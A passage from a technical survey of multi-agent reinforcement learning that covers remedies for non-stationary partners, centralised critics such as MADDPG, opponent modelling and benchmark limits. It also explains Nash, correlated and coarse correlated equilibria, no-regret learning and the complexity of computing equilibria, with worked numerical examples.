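This factor is smallest when the partner is least predictable. Since $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is at most 0.25, $\beta = 1$ shortens a step by no more than 20%. Stronger damping needs a larger $\beta$, which the algorithm adjusts during training. Ganguly and colleagues report almost 100% cooperation under severe partner noise that made the ordinary learners collapse, but also failures when the partner changed too drastically. Those failures are unsurprising, because the factor is always positive and so changes how fast the agent learns but not the direction. Slower learning limits the effect of a temporary disturbance, but it also makes the agent slower to respond if the partner has stopped cooperating for good.

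### Correcting old experience

Damping doesn't fix a replay buffer full of data about policies that the partners no longer use. Foerster and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2017. The first is to reweight each stored experience by how likely the partners' recorded actions are now, compared with how likely they were at the time:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_b w_b \left( y_b - Q_\theta(s_b, a_{i,b}) \right)^2, \qquad w_b = \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{\pi_j^{\text{now}}(a_{j,b} \mid s_b)}{\pi_j^{\text{then}}(a_{j,b} \mid s_b)}$$

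Here $b$ indexes the sampled experiences and $y_b$ is the usual Q-learning target. In the two-action game where both players get 10 for choosing A together and 6 for choosing B together, if the partner has moved from playing A 80% of the time to 20%, an old experience in which the partner played A gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and one in which it played B gets $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The old data then give A a value of $0.8 \times 0.25 \times 10 = 2$ and B a value of $0.2 \times 4 \times 6 = 4.8$, which equal their values against the partner's current policy.

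Reweighting old experiences works less well with many partners, because the weights for each partner are multiplied together. With one partner, the uneven weights reduce a million old experiences to the equivalent of about 308,000. With five partners that have all changed in the same way, the equivalent falls to about 2,800. The learner needs the partners' past and present action probabilities, so the method requires centralised training. The weight covers only one step, so it doesn't correct for what the partners will do later in the episode.

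The second remedy is a "fingerprint", a label that shows roughly which policies the partners had when the agent stored the experience. Using the partners' whole networks as input would be impractical, so Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration $e$ and the exploration rate $\varepsilon$, and learned $Q(o_i, a_i, e, \varepsilon)$ instead of $Q(o_i, a_i)$. In the example, a network with this input can learn values of 8 and 1.2 for the first period and 2 and 4.8 for the second, rather than averaging the two periods. The label identifies a policy only within one training run, and the newest label, which matters most, always has the least data. Foerster and colleagues still found that fingerprints, like reweighting, helped in their StarCraft task.

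An agent could also discard old data if it knew when to do so. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a detector that monitors only the returns of finished episodes. It averages the last eight returns, tracks how sharply that average moves, and uses a statistical test to compare the ten latest values with earlier ones. They trained two agents, a speaker and a listener, for 40,000 episodes and changed the task halfway through, with three runs for each kind of change.

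The detector raised about 11 false alarms before the reward function changed, and its first alarm after the change came about 251 episodes later on average. Without the step that tracks sharp movements, the delay fell to 104 episodes but the false alarms rose to 298. The test missed the change in two of the three runs when it was applied to raw returns. The results were similar when the colours of the landmarks changed.

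Both changes came from outside, and Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did not test a change in a teammate's policy. Such a change would probably be harder to detect, because learning partners usually change gradually and the detector is designed to respond to abrupt movements. Their training setup does show why detection could be useful, since the replay buffer was large enough to hold the whole run, so old experience would never have dropped out by itself.

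### Using everyone's actions during training

Another approach leaves the old data as they are and gives the critic the information it needs to interpret them. The best-known example is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. It extends DDPG, a single-agent actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as how hard to push in each direction. Each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$, which turns its own observation into an action, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, whose inputs are every agent's action and some information $\mathbf{x}$ about the state, usually all the observations together. Training repeats these steps:

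1. Each agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise added for exploration: $a_i = \mu_i(o_i) + \text{noise}$.
2. A shared replay buffer stores $\mathbf{x}$, all the actions, all the rewards and the next $\mathbf{x}'$.
3. For each agent, the learner samples a batch and computes targets. It asks the slowly updated target copies of all the actors, $\mu'_j$, what they would do next: $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i(\mathbf{x}', \mu'_1(o'_1), \dots, \mu'_N(o'_N))$.
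4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the average of $\left( Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y \right)^2$.
5. It moves the actor's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's value, by averaging $\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ with $a_i$ set to $\mu_i(o_i)$.
6. It moves the target copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

Because every agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards can differ or conflict.

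The argument for stationarity is that once we know everyone's actions, their policies tell us nothing more about the next state:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

A stored transition therefore stays valid after the partners change. This argument doesn't cover future returns. Step 3 partly makes up for that because the target uses the actions the partners would take under their current or nearly current policies, instead of the actions they took when the agents stored the experience.

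Step 5 partly reintroduces the problem because it takes the other agents' actions directly from the buffer. In the two-action game with half the data from each period, even a critic with all four payoffs exactly right would produce an update that favours A by 5 to 3, although B is now better. A learner can avoid this by recomputing the other agents' actions with their current policies, as it already does for the target.

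Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a small two-dimensional world. In the cooperative communication task, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the target but couldn't move, while a listener could move but didn't know the target. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the target this often:

| Method | Target reached |
|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 32.0% |
| DQN | 24.8% |
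| TRPO, a forerunner of PPO | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% |

With the older methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspected that the learning signal was inconsistent, since the speaker lost reward when it sent the correct message but the listener moved the wrong way. The older methods could learn the task if the positions were fixed and evenly spread, or if the listener only had to reconstruct the message in one step. In a chase between slow predators and faster prey, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

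These results did much to make centralised critics standard, but the comparison with DDPG doesn't isolate the effect of stationarity. MADDPG's critic for the listener also received the speaker's observation, which contains the target's colour. The listener lacked this information, so access to it could explain some or all of the improvement.

### What a centralised critic does and doesn't change

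Later papers credited centralised critics with better cooperation and more stable learning. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both claims for common-reward tasks with partial observability. They compared a centralised critic, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which takes every agent's history and action as input, with a decentralised critic, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which takes only agent $i$'s. If both are accurate for the current policies, the second is the average of the first over everything agent $i$ can't see:

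$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[ Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i \right]$$

The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. Averaging over the other agents therefore gives the same expected gradient with either critic.

In the climbing game, a centralised critic learns that the agents receive a reward of 11 when both choose A. But agent 1 can change only its own action, and when its partner acts at random, its update for A still averages the rewards 11, −30 and 0. In 50 runs per method, agents trained with either a centralised or a decentralised critic ended up choosing C and C, for a reward of 5, while a central controller found the reward of 11. Similarly, in a task where two agents had to push a heavy box together, agents trained with either critic pushed it to a nearby destination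 for a reward of 10 instead of a distant one for a reward of 100.

Centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, but individual updates vary more with a centralised critic. If the partner plays A 80% of the time in the two-action game, an accurate decentralised critic always values agent 1's A at 8. A centralised critic values it at 10 or 0, depending on the partner's action. These values also average 8, but their variance is 16. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient variance with a centralised critic is never lower than with a decentralised one. Differences in what the other agents have observed can also add to this variance.

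A centralised critic can still be easier to learn. The result about gradients assumes that the critics are already accurate, and the centralised one becomes accurate sooner. It can learn the payoff of 10 from a single try, and that payoff stays correct when the partner's chance of choosing the action needed for it drops from 80% to 20%. Immediately after that change, the decentralised critic still gives 8 for an action that is now worth 2, so its gradient is wrong on average. The centralised critic gives 10 on 20% of tries and 0 on the rest, so its gradient is noisy but right on average. Both methods have to average over the partner's behaviour. The decentralised critic does this while it learns values, so its average can go out of date. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens in the actor's updates and makes them noisy. In games with many steps, the centralised critic goes out of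 date too.

Which problem matters more depends on the task. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), centralised and decentralised critics performed about equally in most environments, including StarCraft combat, but the centralised critic was less stable in a few. One of these was Dec-Tiger, in which two agents choose between two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening for the tiger first reduces their reward, and they get the highest reward by opening the safe door together. With centralised critics, the agents stopped listening and opened a door agreed in advance, apparently because their policies shifted too much for riskier coordination to be worthwhile. In another task, where agents had to catch a moving target together, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to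 12 by 12.

Many centralised critics use the true state of the game instead of the agents' histories, because the state is more compact. Lyu and colleagues prove that this can bias the gradient. In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents always listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. After each has heard the tiger on the left twice, the right-hand door is safe with a probability of 99.9%, and opening it together is worth almost 20. A critic that receives only the tiger's true position gives listening the same value, −18.175, in this situation as when the agents have heard nothing. The actors therefore get no credit for gathering information, which is the main thing they need to learn.

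Giving the critic both the histories and the state removes the bias. In theory this produces the noisiest gradients, but Lyu and colleagues found that it often performed best because the critic was easier to learn. State-only critics did well in most StarCraft scenarios, and Lyu and colleagues argue that hidden information rarely affects the best action there. In the box-pushing task, a state-only critic happened to lead the agents to the distant destination worth 100, but nothing in the method makes the bias favour better outcomes.

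### Predicting the other agents

A centralised critic helps only during training. To adapt while acting, an agent has to estimate what the others will do, which researchers call opponent modelling even when the others are teammates. The simplest version keeps a running frequency of the partner's actions and plays the best response to it:

$$\hat p \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat p + \eta\, \mathbf{1}[a_2 = \mathrm{A}], \qquad a_1 = \arg\max_a \left[ \hat p\, Q(a, \mathrm{A}) + (1-\hat p)\, Q(a, \mathrm{B}) \right]$$

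Here $\mathbf{1}[a_2 = \mathrm{A}]$ is 1 if the partner played A and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.1$, agent 1 switches to B about 12 rounds after its partner goes from playing A 80% of the time to 20%. An independent Q-learner that had the same learning rate and usually played A would still estimate B's value at 1.2, below A's new value of 2, and could correct that estimate only by trying B. If it tried B in one round out of 20, switching would take about 60 rounds. The modelling agent switches sooner because it learns about its partner in every round, whichever action it plays.

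Deep methods replace the frequency with a network. In MADDPG's version, agent $i$ learns a model $\hat\mu_i^j$ of agent $j$ by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \hat\mu_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_i^j) \right]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the entropy term $H$ discourages overconfidence. Lowe and colleagues used these models in place of the real policies when computing the critic's targets. In the communication task, agents did as well as with the true policies, even though the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate. With this method, agents don't need to know their partners' policies, but the model still requires the partners' observations and actions.

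Papoudakis et al. describe several ways to use such predictions in the policy. He et al. (2016) trained a second network to summarise the opponent's behaviour and fed the summary to the network that chooses the agent's actions. Raileanu et al. (2018) had an agent use its own policy to infer its partner's goal. The policy network takes both agents' goals as inputs. To infer the partner's goal, the agent swaps the two inputs and searches for the goal that best explains what the partner did. This avoids training a separate model, but it assumes that the partner would pursue a goal the same way the agent would.

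Lin and colleagues identify two obstacles for any model of other agents based on their past behaviour. The other agents' policies change while the agent collects data, and those agents are building models too, so agent 1 may need to predict what agent 2 thinks agent 1 will do. The paper avoids both obstacles by writing policies as readable program code. A large language model reads the other agents' code and writes a best response, then revises it using the results of test games and checks that the program runs. Lin and colleagues report success in several coordination games and a small grid world. The method requires agents to show each other their code, which competitors would rarely do.

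Even an agent that predicted its partner perfectly wouldn't earn a reward above 7 in the climbing game. To do better, it would have to influence what its partner learns. This is called opponent shaping, and researchers have mostly developed it for games with conflicting rewards.

Without good predictions, an agent can instead prepare for a range of partners. Lowe and colleagues trained two or three policies for each agent and picked one at random for every episode, so that the other agents couldn't specialise against a single policy. In competitive tasks, these ensembles beat agents with one policy.

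### How much the benchmarks show

Independent learners can do well without any of these techniques, although they did badly in MADDPG's tests, as expected. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, de Witt and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own PPO learner and a critic based only on its own observations, a method known as IPPO. It matched or beat the leading centralised methods on many scenarios of the StarCraft benchmark, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) found that IPPO and MAPPO, the version with a centralised critic, both performed strongly across several benchmarks with little tuning.

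PPO differs from the independent learners of 2017 in ways that suit learning while the other agents change. It trains on fresh data rather than a replay buffer that goes stale, and its clipping limits how fast each agent changes. De Witt and colleagues suggested that robustness to non-stationarity might explain their results. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks involve few of the difficulties of multi-agent learning.

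In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. Memory significantly improved performance in only 16 of them (43%). It helped in none of the 16 scenarios based on Overcooked, a cooking game, so agents there could do just as well by reacting to what they currently saw.

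This is evidence that many benchmarks require little memory. Tessera and colleagues also tested for coordination and found it in most scenarios on each of two measures. Synchronous coordination, which appeared in 24 scenarios (65%), means that two agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain. Temporal coordination, which appeared in 30 (81%), means that one agent's past helps predict another's next action even when the second agent's own past is taken into account.

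Both percentages may be too high. A scenario counted if any agent, under any of the four training set-ups, scored above the average for shuffled data, and chance alone could often produce such a score. Agents without memory also choose their actions independently given their current observations, so any synchronous link between their actions must come from estimation error. Nor does a link between actions prove that the task requires coordination. Showing that would require preventing the agents from coordinating and measuring how much reward they lose.

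Memory did not significantly improve performance in the card game Hanabi, even though players must remember hints. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use memory well. In SMAX, a fast imitation of the StarCraft benchmark, memory helped in all 12 scenarios, which fits poorly with the view that StarCraft agents rarely need information beyond what they can currently see. The particle world that Lowe and colleagues used was the only suite in which every scenario passed all the study's tests, so by this standard MADDPG's early results came from one of the more demanding benchmarks.

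*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) found that policies with nearly identical returns could differ substantially in how often agents chose the same task, stood idle or got in each other's way. In one test, penalising agents for choosing the same task changed how they coordinated but had little effect on their task return. A tie between IPPO and MAPPO therefore doesn't mean that their agents learned to work together equally well.

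## What goes wrong when agents' rewards conflict

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. If player 1 always plays heads, it earns 1 per round against an opponent who always plays heads and −1 against one who always plays tails, so its policy has no definite return until we specify the opponent. Agents Lab therefore calls "each agent maximises its own return" an ill-posed problem. Albrecht instead makes the goal a Nash equilibrium there, but finding one is generally not a maximisation problem, because each agent's task depends on the solutions to the others' tasks and no single number has to rise as the agents approach a solution. As a result, selfish learners can settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them, fail to settle at all, or aim at different equilibria.

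### Settling on a bad outcome

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. When agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, agent 1's expected reward is

$$U_1 = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

The slope of $U_1$ in $p$ is $-(1+q)$, which is negative whatever agent 2 does. A policy-gradient learner therefore always lowers its probability of cooperating. If both agents start with a cooperation probability of 0.5, each initially gets 2.25 on average. With a step size of 0.05, after eight steps both always defect and each gets 1.

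Each agent's update leaves out its effect on the other agent's reward. At the start, lowering $p$ by 0.01 raises agent 1's reward by 0.015 and lowers agent 2's by 0.035. Agent 2 does the same to agent 1, so both end up worse off.

Defecting is the best response to every policy the partner might have, so an agent would still defect if its partner were frozen or perfectly predicted. The defection is therefore not caused by non-stationarity. Imperfect learning sometimes does better. The Q-learners that Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed could earn more than the equilibrium reward, but only by never converging.

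Repeating the game makes cooperation possible if the agents can remember what happened. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A policy that ignores the history can't carry out this threat. With a discount factor $\gamma$, continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\gamma \ge 0.5$, and at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is worth 60 against 24. However, defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe more general results called folk theorems. If agents care enough about the future, an equilibrium can support any achievable returns that give each agent at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its return.

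### Never settling

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to play heads half the time. Let $x$ be the amount by which player 1's probability of heads exceeds one half, and $y$ the same for player 2. The choices match with probability $\frac12 + 2xy$, so the expected rewards are $U_1 = 4xy$ and $U_2 = -4xy$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

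$$x' = x + 4\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 4\eta x$$

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from equilibrium. The cross terms $8\eta xy$ and $-8\eta xy$ cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

At $\eta = 0.05$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 4% a step. Suppose player 1 starts by playing heads 60% of the time and player 2 half the time. After about 82 steps, the pair of probabilities has circled the equilibrium two and a half times, and the distance has grown from 0.1 to 0.5. Around then the probabilities start to hit 0 or 1, and the players keep circling near those limits.

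Smaller steps slow the spiral but can't reverse it, because $1 + 16\eta^2$ is above 1 for every step size. With infinitesimal steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Their average reward over a full circle is 0, the same as at equilibrium, but a player's policy at any one moment may be easy to beat. If player 1 plays heads 90% of the time, an opponent who always plays tails wins an average of 0.8 per round.

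Such circles require some conflict between the players' rewards. Albrecht and colleagues present an analysis by Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) of infinitesimal gradient steps in two-player, two-action games. For each player, $u_i$ is the change in the slope of that player's reward as the probability that the other player takes its first action goes from 0 to 1. In matching pennies, these numbers are 4 and −4. Closed loops occur only if the two numbers have opposite signs. In a common-reward game the numbers are equal, so closed loops cannot occur. The "win or learn fast" rule was designed for games with such loops, and its changing step sizes turn them into inward spirals.

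### Aiming at different equilibria

In the game of Chicken, two agents drive towards each other, and each can stay on course or leave the road. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, each gets 0 if both stay and 6 if both leave. If only one stays, that agent gets 7 and the other gets 2. There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent stays and the other leaves. In the third, each stays with probability 1/3 and gets about 4.67 on average. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which only it stays, but if both act on that preference, both stay and get 0.

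Gradient learners do converge in this game, but the outcome can depend on chance. Let $p$ and $q$ be the agents' probabilities of staying. The slope of agent 1's reward with respect to $p$ is $1 - 3q$, and that of agent 2's with respect to $q$ is $1 - 3p$, so every gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference $p - q$ by $1 + 3\eta$. Whichever agent starts out slightly more likely to stay ends up with 7, and the other with 2. For neural networks, the random initial weights could determine which agent that is. If two agents that learned to stay in separate training runs are later paired, they will crash.

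Equilibrium selection can go wrong even when the agents agree on which equilibrium is best. In Albrecht and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 3. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than two-thirds of the time. Against a partner choosing at random, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare 2.5, so both learners start to hunt hare more often, which increases hare's advantage for the other. Game theorists call the equilibrium in which both hunt hare risk-dominant. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), noisy independent learners tend to select it rather than the equilibrium with the highest rewards, which is one of the ways single-agent intuitions fail.

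In the Stag Hunt, players could coordinate by following a rule to choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. When rewards conflict, there may be no such equilibrium, and other rules may not single one out either. Battle of the Sexes, for instance, has one equilibrium that gives the players 10 and 7 and another that gives them 7 and 10. Both have the same total welfare, 17, and the same product of rewards, 70, which is a simple measure of fairness, so neither measure can decide between them. Messages could help the players agree, but each player has a reason to hold out for its favourite equilibrium, and neither is bound by what it announces.

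### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

The agents in Chicken could do better with something like a traffic light. Suppose a device picks with equal probability among three joint actions, in which both agents leave, only agent 1 stays, or only agent 2 stays. It tells each agent only its own action. When an agent is told to leave, the other stays half the time, so leaving is worth 4 on average and staying 3.5. When an agent is told to stay, the other leaves, so staying is worth 7 and leaving 6. Each agent therefore does best to follow the advice if the other does, and each gets 5 on average.

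This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Formally, it is a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions such that no agent gains by replacing any recommended action $a_i$ with another action $a_i'$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i, a_i, a_i'$$

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. The agent has to decide before seeing its recommendation whether to follow the device or commit to one fixed action, so only the total over all recommendations matters:

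$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma(\mathbf{a}) \left[ R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - R_i(\mathbf{a}) \right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i, a_i'$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' actions are independent, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same when each agent has two actions, but can differ when each has three. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a device tells both players to choose the same action, picking each action a third of the time. Every round is a draw, and no fixed action would do better than 0 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" knows that the other will also play rock and would switch to paper. Albrecht and colleagues write that the coarse correlated and Nash equilibria of this game coincide,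 which is true of how often each player uses each action, but not of how often each pair of actions occurs.

Some correlated equilibria are much worse than others. The table shows four ways of playing Chicken in which each agent stays as often as the other.

| Chicken | Both leave | One stays | Both stay | Average reward each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Nash equilibrium | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.67 |
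| The device described above | 33% | 67% | 0% | 5 |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.25 |
| Correlated equilibrium with the lowest total | 0% | 80% | 20% | 3.6 |

The worst of these has a lower total reward than any Nash equilibrium of the game. Even the best gives the agents less than the 6 each they would get if both always left, because an agent that expects the other to leave would rather stay.

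### What learners without regret reach

Agents don't need a device to reach these equilibria, because their own learning can produce the correlation. The key quantity is regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned over $T$ rounds with the best single fixed action, given what the others actually did:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ R_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - R_i(\mathbf{a}^t) \right]$$

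An agent has no regret if $\text{Regret}_i(T)/T$ is at most zero in the limit. Regret matching, due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2000), is a simple way to achieve this. After every round, the agent computes the average regret for each action, sets negative values to zero, and plays each action with probability proportional to its resulting value. The average regret is then at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the other agents do.

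To see where this leads, let $\sigma_T(\mathbf{a})$ be the fraction of the $T$ rounds in which the agents played the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Grouping the rounds by joint action turns the average regret into

$$\frac{\text{Regret}_i(T)}{T} = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma_T(\mathbf{a}) \left[ R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - R_i(\mathbf{a}) \right]$$

This sum also appears in the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no agent could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round by committing to a fixed action, so the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$. Even if the agents choose independently in every round, their actions can be correlated over the whole record because their policies change in response to one another.

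Reaching the smaller set of correlated equilibria requires a stricter test, which also checks whether the agent would have done better by replacing one particular action with another every time it played the first. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often mistakenly claim that ordinary no-regret learning reaches correlated equilibria.

A lack of regret does not imply a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating in every round. An agent's average regret is therefore at least the fraction of rounds in which it cooperated, so an agent with almost no average regret must almost never cooperate. Now suppose two agents play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying each other's last action. Over 100 rounds each earns 300, but each has a regret of 200, because always defecting against 100 rounds of cooperation would have earned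 500. Regret is a poor guide when other agents respond, because it is calculated as if their actions were fixed. If one agent had really always defected, the other would have defected from the second round on, and the first would have earned only 104.

The latest policies need not converge either. When Albrecht and colleagues had two regret-matching agents play rock-paper-scissors for 10,000 episodes, the frequency of each action steadily approached a third, but the agents' policies kept changing widely. Gradient ascent behaves similarly in matching pennies. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that it has no regret if its step size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so its average play approaches equal shares of heads and tails. Yet each step still moves the current policies further from equal shares, except where probabilities hit their limits of 0 or 1. In deep learning, a network's latest weights represent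 only the latest policy, so anyone relying on this guarantee about average play has to track the average separately.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each agent can play its own average policy, and the pair will be close to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, playing the average policies independently can destroy the correlation between the agents' actions. Suppose the agents in Chicken take turns staying and leaving, earning an average of 4.5 each. If each instead stays half the time independently of the other, they crash in a quarter of the rounds, average only 3.75 each, and are no longer at an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only convergence to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, not to any one of them, so the record of play may keep drifting from one to another.

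### Which equilibria are hard to compute

Yu and colleagues say that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in two-player zero-sum games. This is a mistake. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, solves zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time, as Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, also note. Player 1 chooses probabilities $x_a$ for its actions to make the opponent's best reward, $v$, as small as possible:

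$$\min_{x,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_a R_2(a, b) \le v \;\text{ for every action } b, \quad \sum_a x_a = 1, \quad x_a \ge 0$$

In matching pennies, if player 1 plays heads with probability $h$, the opponent's expected reward is $2h - 1$ for tails and $1 - 2h$ for heads. The larger of these two rewards is smallest at $h = 0.5$, where both are 0. Each player can solve its program separately because an opponent that maximises its own reward minimises the player's.

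Yu and colleagues probably had in mind the hardness result for two-player general-sum games, where this shortcut doesn't exist. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it in 2006, shortly after Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for three or more players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a huge graph of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path and a quick way to find each point's neighbours, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems or has proved that none exists.

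Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't generally avoid this difficulty, and it can give the players much lower rewards than an exact one. Albrecht and colleagues describe a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives both players 100. Another outcome gives both players 1, yet it counts as an approximate equilibrium because neither can gain more than 1 by switching, however large the 100 is made. Requiring a high total reward also makes the task harder, since deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given total reward is NP-hard.

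Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of matrix games are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. A Nash equilibrium also requires each joint action's probability to be the product of the agents' individual action probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

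In stochastic games, this advantage depends on the kind of policy. Daskalakis and colleagues studied stationary Markov policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone and use the same rule at every time step. They proved that even approximating a coarse correlated equilibrium in these policies is PPAD-hard when two players take turns and the discount factor is fixed. The proof relies on turn-taking because, when only one player's action matters in each state, there is nothing to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium.

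This left open whether the difficulty came only from that trick. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it did not. They studied games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes. Coarse correlated equilibria in these games need not yield Nash equilibria, but the problem is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player.

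Other kinds of policy avoid the obstacle. If the policy may change with the time step, working backwards from the last step gives an equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns one in polynomial time. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, achieve something similar with policies that may depend on the history, and their method also finds Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum stochastic games. In Farina and colleagues' games, letting the players share one random number at the start is enough. Deep reinforcement learning commonly uses a network that takes only the current state as input, which is the kind of policy for which the problem is hard. These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier.

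### Learning without knowing the others' rewards

A fast algorithm that reads the whole payoff table still wouldn't explain how players could learn an equilibrium for themselves, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out. Most learners know only their own rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs:

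$$\dot{x}_i = F_i(x_1, \dots, x_n;\, u_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy, $\dot{x}_i$ is how fast it changes, and $u_i$ is its payoff function. Independent policy gradients fit this description. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth rule of this form leads stably to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. Their proof does not assume that the agents try to improve their rewards, so the obstacle is a lack of information.

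In one example, three players are arranged in a circle, each with two actions, and each is rewarded only for choosing differently from the next player. Player $i$ receives $a_i$ if it chooses the first action and the next player chooses the second, and 1 if the choices are reversed. At equilibrium, each player must make the previous player indifferent between its two actions, so player 1 chooses its first action with probability $a_3/(1 + a_3)$, which depends on player 3's payoffs and not on its own.

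Suppose the other two players choose each action half the time while player 1 chooses its first action 60% of the time. If $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $a_3 = 1.5$, this is the equilibrium, and player 1 must stay at 60%. If $a_3 = 1$, player 1 should return to its equilibrium probability of 50%. But player 1 sees the same strategies and has the same payoffs in both games, so an uncoupled rule must produce the same adjustment in both. A rule that keeps player 1 at 60% in the first game also keeps it there in the second, so player 1's own adjustment doesn't correct its deviation.

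The same holds for the other two players, so near the equilibrium of the second game, each player's deviation has no effect on its own adjustment. These three zero effects add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether small deviations grow or shrink. Because that sum is zero, the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts, as they would need to for every deviation to die out.

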